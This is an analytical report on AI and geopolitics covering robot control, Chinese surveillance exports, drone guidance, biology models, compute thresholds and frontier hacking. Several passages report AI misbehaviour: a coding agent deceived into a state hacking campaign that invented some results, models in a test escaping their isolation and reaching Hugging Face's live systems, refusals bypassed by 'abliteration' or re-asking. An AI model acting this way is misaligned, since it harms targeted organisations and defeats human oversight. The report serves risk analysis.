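| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's first place depended on the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would have led by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the specialised controllers did not. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra soon lost first place.

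The open-ended results still cast doubt on whether small vision-language models understand enough for robotics. Astra solved 40% of tasks in which the robot had to complete an equation, while no specialised controller solved any. It arranged blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the best specialised controller. Limited understanding evidently held the specialised controllers back on tasks like these. Using a larger model inside the controller might not fix this, because training on robot movements may also weaken the small model's knowledge of language.

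Precise movement also remains a bottleneck. In one task with game tiles, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while the best specialist succeeded in 90% of attempts. When building a tower, Astra knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. In a small trial on a real robot, *VICTR* (2026) similarly found that Astra planned well but specialised controllers carried out the movements better.

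Precise information about the scene can make up for some of this weakness. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, from January 2026, a Claude-based coding agent with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded in 85% of tasks on LIBERO, the benchmark that Berman and colleagues adapted. A real robot has no such data about its surroundings. But Berman and colleagues found that a simple tool for measuring the distance to a point in the picture raised one model's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

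### Speed, price and hybrid control

Controlling a legged robot's joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, but the models that Berman and colleagues tested produced between 0.2 and 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A humanoid may fall over while it waits for its next instruction, a risk that an arm fixed to a table doesn't face. Williams points out that Astra also pauses for seconds at a time and is far too large to run on board a robot.

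Controlling a robot this way is also expensive. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a test by the data company Toloka in which Astra controlled a two-armed robot at about $5 per attempt. In the harder test, Astra picked the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. A laboratory might pay that to avoid weeks of programming, but a factory that repeats the movement thousands of times a day would not.

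Combining the two kinds of model avoids some of these problems. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Galbot, a Chinese robotics company, reached 48% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks by having Astra correct the robot's targets while the specialised controller π0.5 carried out the movements. But in the July tests, every general-purpose model lowered the success rate of a controller that could already do the tasks, by overriding good decisions. The best models did help on three new tasks that the controller could not do alone.

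Newer models have made progress on some tasks and almost none on others. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well models could operate a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. After five practice attempts at each task, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano and at fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

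There is less evidence that frontier models will help researchers build better specialised controllers. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at programming a robot dog to do a set of tasks. However, the people were not robotics experts, and faster programming does not remove the need for real-world data. Williams expects researchers to use Astra to create simulations and training data, but it is too early to say how much better the resulting robots will be.

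### How companies have reacted

Some companies are already acting as if robotics will become part of general-purpose AI. By November 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, as Shao reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). OpenAI had begun the year expecting to build on its video models, then found that its general-purpose models could control robots directly. It was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation reflects financial as well as scientific considerations.

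*Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (徐, 2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that his biggest mistake was not having believed enough in AI. It also reports that ByteDance was advertising dozens of robotics jobs and that investors had become more cautious about specialist robotics companies. *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (虎嗅网, 2026) also describes growing pressure on Chinese companies that build robot-only models. However, most participants at IROS, a major robotics conference, expected general-purpose and specialised models to divide the work between them.

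China has a lot to lose if the best robots come to depend on models the size of GPT-6 Astra. On RoboDojo's leaderboard, the controllers from Xiaomi and Meituan both ranked above Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Researchers at Chinese and Hong Kong universities helped create the benchmark, so Chinese teams may have been more likely to enter, but their results are strong. Robotics currently needs little compute, so China's chip shortage hardly matters there. GPT-6 Astra took about 15,000 times as much training compute as π0.5, and a shift to models of that size would make robotics one of the fields where the shortage matters most.

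### When the uneven pattern would last

China's strength in specialised systems should keep its value where a machine has to respond quickly, cheaply and without a network connection. This covers most cameras, the moment-to-moment control of robots and cars, and military drones. China's strength would also last if robot dexterity continues to depend on data from real robots, since China makes and uses so many of them.

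The pattern would weaken if frontier models became fast and cheap enough to do this work themselves, or if developers could distil them into small models that run on board, as *VICTR* proposes. Distillation would probably help China more than a need for ever larger models would, because Chinese companies could train the small versions with few chips. They would still need a strong teacher model, either an American one or a Chinese one that had caught up. At the average lag of seven months, a Chinese model would match Astra in about April 2027, although that lag comes from general tests and may not apply to robotics.

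Control from the cloud could even make China's stock of machines a bigger advantage. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola describes how an online model could operate cars and factory arms with only a software update. The country with the most robots would then have the most machines to upgrade. China already has the machines, so its position would depend mainly on whether it could build good enough general-purpose models or foreign companies let it use theirs.

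## Risks from surveillance and weapons that need little computing power

Facial recognition and drones that recognise tanks need very little compute, so the harm from them should depend mainly on whether a government wants them, has data to train them on, and can buy cameras, drones and ordinary chips. Serious harm could therefore occur in countries far from the AI frontier. The evidence mostly supports this, although armies have also begun to use general-purpose models.

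### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They matched these by prefecture and quarter to the police contracts from their earlier study of how government data affected firms.

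Police buy more surveillance technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases of facial recognition software rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by about 0.4. A year after buying the software, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

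The effect on later unrest is harder to measure. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people turn out but does not depend on what the police have bought. From 18 weather measures, and a record of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, a statistical procedure picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. In simplified form, the model is:

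unrest = a × protest weather + b × stock of facial recognition + c × protest weather × stock of facial recognition

With all variables measured in standard deviations, a was 0.92 and c was −0.23. One standard deviation more protest weather therefore raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the police had an average stock of facial recognition, but by only 0.69, about a quarter less, where their stock was one standard deviation larger. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from almost zero to about a half, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

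Other checks support the finding. Facial recognition combined with new cameras reduced the effect of protest weather by about 60%, while cameras alone did not. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run prefectures buying more technology. Censorship could hide some unrest from the database, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

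Counts of protests leave out much of the harm. The Associated Press (2025) reported that officials in Xinjiang classed people as high, medium or low risk, often using a 100-point score that fell if they had a beard or were Uyghur. Calculating such a score takes almost no computing power. The system depends on a government willing to collect the data and use it to restrict people's movements.

### Who buys surveillance AI from whom

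Police contracts in China also help the technology spread abroad. In the 2023 study, winning a contract that followed local unrest roughly tripled a firm's likelihood of starting to export.

The same economists' *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, closely followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

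The table gives the average number of deals per importing country. The shares in the last row follow from the averages.

| | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All surveillance AI deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals with Chinese sellers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals with American sellers | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| China's share of deals | 9% | 26% |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much, partly because they are richer. But the economists found that, relative to 16 other categories of advanced goods, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points. They found no such pattern in American exports. The comparison is crude because the other categories are broad enough to include steam turbines, and because it compares customs records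 with press releases.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. They did not import more of China's other advanced goods in those years, and mature democracies showed neither pattern. The imports coincided with a decline in the fairness of elections and other institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, since a government tightening its control might buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time.

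A deal is also weak evidence of repression, because the list includes contracts for traffic management and for security on the bridge between Hong Kong and Macao, which the German company Bosch equipped. But the prices show how accessible the technology is. The value was known in about 5% of cases, and among these the median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million, less than a twentieth of the lowest estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

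### Surveillance research and Western suppliers

China's exports draw on a large body of research, but Chinese researchers specialise in surveillance less than one might expect. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) searched English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 for six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and following one person across several cameras. About 14,000 of 260,000 papers, or 5.5%, dealt with at least one.

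China's share of these surveillance papers rose from 36% to 42% over the period. Surveillance papers made up only 6% of Chinese vision research in 2019, compared with 4% in the United States and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China leads in surveillance research mainly because it does so much vision research. Research on following people across cameras is an exception, and China produced 56% of the world's papers on it. Chinese researchers co-authored 28% of American researchers' surveillance papers.

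These counts probably miss a good deal of police and military work. In a 2021 study, CSET found that Chinese security forces publish the overwhelming majority of their AI research in Chinese, and that computer vision is their most active field.

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, give a much larger estimate of the link between vision research and surveillance. They examined patents that cited papers from the field's main conference. Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share with a citing patent that mentioned surveillance or a related term rose from half in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. This measure leaves out papers that no patent cited, and a patent may mention surveillance as only one of many uses. But unlike a count of surveillance tasks, it includes general methods that are later used in surveillance products. Acharya and colleagues give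 an example: in one leading Chinese paper on following people across cameras, most of the improvement came from general techniques for training neural networks. A government could therefore do little to slow surveillance technology by restricting only surveillance research.

Western companies supplied equipment as well as ideas for Chinese surveillance. An Associated Press investigation found that Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems until the United States imposed sanctions. The investigation drew on leaked emails, procurement records and more than 100 interviews, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese partner advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition". Nvidia and Intel chips were still critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025, according to Associated Press reporting on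 procurement records. The companies that replied said they had complied with export controls and other laws. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had also sold surveillance tools to Chinese public bodies.

Low-compute surveillance still depends partly on imported hardware, but the chips are ordinary ones that many companies sell. Western police forces buy the same surveillance software and can also do harm with it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to video of a shoplifter.

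### How a drone recognises a target

Target recognition uses the same kind of software as a traffic camera. Before a mission, developers train a small detector on labelled pictures of vehicles taken from above in different weather. In flight, the detector marks likely targets in the camera's picture and gives each a score. A second program follows the chosen object from frame to frame, and the autopilot steers towards it.

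A weapon's target detector, like the detector in a street camera, needs only a tiny fraction of an H100's speed and can run on a chip that costs a few hundred dollars. Making it reliable is the hard part, because smoke, camouflage and decoys can confuse it. A detector trained to recognize tanks also cannot judge whether the people beside a tank are surrendering.

A person still chooses the target for most such drones. The software takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or hills often break the radio link. Some drones can also search for targets by themselves, which makes mistakes harder to stop.

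### What Russia and Ukraine have used

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has built a frontier system, but both have used AI-guided drones in combat. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that automatic guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without automatic guidance and one or two with it. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and drone makers benefit from high figures.

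AI guidance for drones is cheap. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 per kit. Russia has obtained parts for such systems without official access to them. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, contained an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer meant for robots and cameras.

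Ukraine's main asset is data. By December 2024, a Ukrainian system called OCHI had gathered two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews, according to Reuters. A country at peace could not easily collect the same material, regardless of how many H100 chips it owned.

AI guidance was still rare in 2024. Bondar reports that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year and produced nearly two million drones in total, so about one in 200 had AI guidance. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables. Most of the damage drones have done in the war has therefore come from cheap hardware and human pilots, though the use of AI is growing.

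China's influence over this war comes from its hardware, not its frontier models. Both sides rely heavily on Chinese motors, cameras and batteries, and since 2023 China has restricted exports of some drones and drone parts.

### What the Chinese military has asked for

China's own armed forces want vision systems for many more purposes. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The CSET researchers used a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset.

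Many requests concerned finding and tracking targets. The PLA wanted software to combine pictures from satellites, drones and ground cameras, spot camouflaged soldiers, and identify submarines from the sounds they make. The researchers noticed that the PLA was particularly interested in detecting American ships and submarines, which could matter in a war over Taiwan. The PLA also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

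The PLA also requested systems resembling those used in police surveillance, including cameras that could recognise people in masks, or identify a face turned 60 degrees to the side with up to 97% accuracy. One system had to store at least five million faces. Other requests were for tools to make and detect deepfakes (convincing fake videos or recordings), including portable equipment for use in Tibet.

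Most budgets were relatively small, and many contracts allowed only three to six months. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying many ideas quickly and expects some to fail. The requests also seem aimed at commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, though many exclude companies less than three years old. Small budgets and short deadlines suit specialised systems, since a firm can adapt an existing detector in a few months but could not train a frontier model in that time.

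The requests indicate which capabilities the PLA wants, but not whether it has them. The researchers could not tell which projects succeeded, and their data do not include secret programmes. Their definition of "AI-related" is also broad enough to include data storage and virtual reality. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, because the documents are no longer online and the report does not identify them individually.

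### The dispute over chip controls

If useful military AI needs so little compute, American limits on advanced chips may not do much to restrain the PLA. Critics of the controls point out that most weapons run on older chips, which China can make itself. Nvidia's Jensen Huang adds that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

In April 2026, two of the CSET researchers replied in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick). They argue that American compute reaches the PLA in two ways. The PLA uses commercial language models that Chinese companies trained on American chips and also tries to obtain the chips directly.

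The researchers cite an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, another for DeepSeek in a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. A PLA laboratory also asked for 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025, and a different unit had sought to rent older Nvidia chips through a cloud provider. The researchers found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, but could not tell how much the PLA received. Many other requests required Chinese technology, which gives Huang's argument some support.

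Export controls are unlikely to block orders as small as 16 chips when the median estimate is that 140,000 were smuggled in 2024 alone. They could do more by slowing the civilian companies whose models the PLA adopts, but they can delay only better models, because the PLA can keep using any it has already downloaded. The laboratory that wanted the H100s planned to run DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B, which are far from the frontier and fit on one or two H100s each. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's open-weight model Llama.

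The argument about older chips therefore holds for cameras, drone guidance and most of the target recognition in the procurement requests. It is weaker for hacking, planning and analyzing large amounts of text, where the newest general-purpose models are much better than those of a year earlier, so a lag of several months could matter to an army. McFaul and Bresnick make a reasonable case that chip controls have some military effect, but their evidence doesn't show how large it is.

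### Specialised biology models

AI models for biology could enable much more serious harm with only modest compute. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California published in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per letter, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 720 H100s could perform in 90 days. Most university groups lack that much compute, but it is less than half a per cent of what was used to train Grok 4.

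Such models can help researchers understand diseases and design treatments, but people fear that someone could also use them to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used related models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and the team needed a laboratory and expert knowledge to make them, so the experiment is not evidence that a novice could build a weapon.

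Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, but the model is open-weight, so others can train it further. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only 3% of about 370 biology models had any safeguards. The risk probably depends more on access to laboratories, materials and skilled people than on access to chips.

### Which rules apply

Compute thresholds miss nearly all of these systems, so any legal limits have to come from rules about particular uses, exports or data. The European Union's AI Act, which has some of the strictest such rules, bans indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Many other biometric systems count as high-risk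 and must meet requirements such as testing and human oversight.

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not stop a European company from selling a system abroad for a use that would be illegal in the EU. Separate EU export rules can require a licence for surveillance technology that might be used for internal repression, but they depend on national authorities and on what the exporter knows about the buyer.

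The United States has no general federal law on police use of facial recognition, though some states and cities restrict it. The US Entity List limits what companies such as Hikvision can buy from American suppliers, but other countries can still buy these companies' cameras. China's rules on facial recognition, in force since June 2025, restrict businesses more than the police, because they allow cameras in public places for public security.

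The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians whatever technology they use. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty specifically about them. The main international arrangement on missile and drone exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime, is voluntary and focuses on systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A small attack drone is far below that limit, and its guidance software can be downloaded from another country.

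Biology models also fall into a gap in regulation. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the compute in the EU's threshold for the most advanced models, and it would probably not count as general-purpose anyway, because it handles only DNA. A 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would have covered Evo 2, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Once a sequence has been designed, companies that make DNA can still check orders for dangerous sequences, which works whatever model the customer used. In most countries this screening has been voluntary.

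## Risks from frontier systems and from depending on them

Some dangers appear first in the most capable general-purpose systems: skilled hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Only a few companies can train such systems. Everyone else rents access or waits for an open-weight model, and a country that rents access can lose it suddenly.

### Dangers that appear first at the frontier

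The evidence of risk from frontier systems is clearest for hacking. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), and move from one computer to the next while keeping track of passwords and failed attempts. Specialised tools have long done parts of this work, but linking the steps takes programming skill, broad knowledge and persistence, which are frontier systems' greatest strengths.

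In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, and it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts the incident, for which Anthropic is the only source. The hackers told the agent that it was testing defences, and it did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and people had to check the agent's results because it invented some of them.

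Models have become much better at hacking since then. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, then built harder simulated networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, without human help or a route planted by the designers. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. In this case the newest danger did appear where compute was greatest, since GPT-6 Astra has the largest published estimate of training compute.

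A general-purpose model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon by explaining technical papers, planning the work and working out why an experiment failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This help should appear first in large models because it requires wide knowledge, which small distilled models tend to lose. Specialised biology models such as Evo 2 pose a related risk and use far less compute.

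Loss of control means that an AI system does something the people responsible for it cannot stop or correct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a limited failure of this kind during a test. Several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated environment, had obtained credentials, found an unknown weakness and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski object to news reports that the models "went rogue". They argue that the models did as they were told, which was to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the fault lay with the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

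They are right about who was to blame. But the models were capable enough to get past their containment, and better models will need stronger containment. Failures like this will probably happen first at frontier developers, which run the strongest models before anyone else and often test them with the safeguards off.

### How few companies and countries are involved

The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and all 50 of the top-ranked models come from them, according to Center for a New American Security figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. In a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, the two countries also account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database. Including the recent models for which the database has no estimates would hardly change their share, since the developers are nearly all American or Chinese.

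High costs limit the development of frontier models to a few companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that a cluster of 100,000 chips requires $3 billion to $5 billion in capital. Regulators therefore have only a handful of companies to watch, but a mistake at one of them can affect users worldwide.

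### What compute thresholds cover

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that exceed its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

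The table compares published estimates with both thresholds. Most figures come from Epoch AI, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives its estimate for GPT-5. Parekh cites the figure for GPT-6 Astra, and those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Evo 2 are calculated from the models' parameter counts and training data.

| Model | Country | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
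|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | about 9 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | United States | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | United States | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GLM-4-Plus (Z.ai) | China | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | China | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
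| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | China | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | China | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Falcon-180B | United Arab Emirates | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | South Korea | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Evo 2 (biology) | United States | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| YOLOX-X (object detection) | China | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | No | No |

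Chinese companies passed the EU's compute threshold in 2024 despite the chip shortage. No Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, reached California's threshold, and the largest used about a third of the compute needed.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also excludes some of the best American models. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, falls below it on this estimate. So do most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Anthropic's Sam McCandlish is right about their compute. The EU's lower threshold covers GPT-5 but may not cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was only about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate for V4-Pro is 3% below the EU threshold but includes only the main phase of training, so the later phases could well have raised the total above the threshold.

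Efficient design makes such cases more common. Moonshot has not published the training compute of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. If K3 used 3% of them for each token and trained on as much text as V4-Pro, which also uses 3%, its training compute would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but about a sixth of California's.

Thresholds also leave out compute used after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. The numbers are illustrative, but reasoning models and agents do rely heavily on inference compute.

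A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, when most of them will be far from the frontier. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exempt every Chinese and French model in the table. The paper also notes that nobody has an independent technical means of checking the compute developers report.

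A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, but a poor test of whether a model is safe, especially for specialised systems, nearly all of which fall far below both thresholds.

### What Kimi K3 could do

Governments used Kimi K3 to test how far frontier hacking skills had spread. The British and American institutes published their results in July 2026, a few days before the model's parameters were due to become public.

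ExploitBench tests models on 41 known weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for steps such as making the program crash. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command and so take over the target. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 scored 32% overall but never reached the highest level, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. If the tasks are typical, K3's true success rate at that level was probably below 7%.

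The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

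K3's one success in ten attempts on the simulated network shows that it could succeed, but is weak evidence of how often it would, since the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. At a rate of 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts would be riskier for the attacker on a real network, because the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulated network also had a deliberately planted route.

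Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but had no verified successes in the hardest set of challenges.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. If American models usually refuse to write exploits, K3 would have had few examples to learn from. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3's successor matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

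### Whether a lag makes a country safer

A country short of chips may pose somewhat less frontier risk, because its companies reach each dangerous ability later. The delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this preparation time at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's separate index gave six to seven months for a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

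Whether organisations have enough time to fix software weaknesses depends on how quickly they act. A browser company can send users an update within days, but a hospital may run old software for years. Woodward and Rogoyski think frontier systems may already be finding weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them.

Once the delay is over, an open-weight model can spread more widely than a closed one. Its developer can no longer monitor users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that removing the safeguards can expose biological as well as hacking abilities. Removing them can also take little computing power. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing models for national use, describes a 15-minute trial on eight chips of "abliteration", a technique that suppresses a model's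 refusals. The model was small, but even a far larger one would need only a tiny fraction of its original training compute.

Running the best open models privately is harder. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for K3, so most people will use it through a cloud company, which can keep records and block suspicious users. But governments and well-funded criminals could buy or rent the chips. Using the model may also be cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a long simulated attack costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, though the cheaper models do not get as far.

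China's chip shortage may even encourage open release, as Moonshot's trouble serving K3's customers suggests.

Hackers can also use models built in other countries. The group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using an American model through commercial accounts. China's lag in building models is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese hackers can do now, unless American companies are good at detecting them.

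A close pursuer can also pressure the leader to hurry. A company that is four months ahead and spends two more months on testing gives up half its lead. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the United States and China racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about them. It also shows that much of the race is among American companies. K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). American developers would probably hurry even if China were two years behind.

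Scarce compute might also reduce safety work, since a company short of chips may prefer to use them for training and serving customers. In the years for which Denain and Wu have figures, devoting 1% of compute for experiments to safety would have meant spending about $45 million at OpenAI and about $1.1 million at MiniMax. But basic tests for dangerous abilities do not cost much. Ten of AISI's simulated attacks cost $850 at Opus prices. A shortage of chips could explain why a company does little research on new safeguards or does not monitor every conversation, but it is a poor reason to release a model without testing whether it can hack.

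All this suggests that China's chip shortage makes a dangerous new AI capability less likely to appear there first, but does much less to prevent that capability from becoming freely available there.

### Safety practice in China and the United States

The leading American companies usually keep the parameters of their strongest models private, so they can check requests with separate software, ban users and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Anthropic initially released its Mythos model only to approved institutions. Leading Chinese developers more often publish the parameters, so their main remaining protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests.

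That protection has been weak in recent Chinese models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks at first but complied when the testers asked again. We can't directly compare the two countries' safeguards from these results, because the institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability.

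In October 2026 Moonshot tried a method that also works for open-weight models. It removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training text and practice tasks, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026). K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, failing about twice as often as a similar version without these measures, which scored 90.5%. But the earlier K3 had scored only 33%, so general progress in programming and reasoning raised the score far more than filtering lowered it.

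Moonshot also said that it aims not to release open models that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company several months behind the frontier will nearly always keep this promise, because some closed model can already do what its new model does. The promise also does not distinguish between an ability that a few companies control and one that anyone can download.

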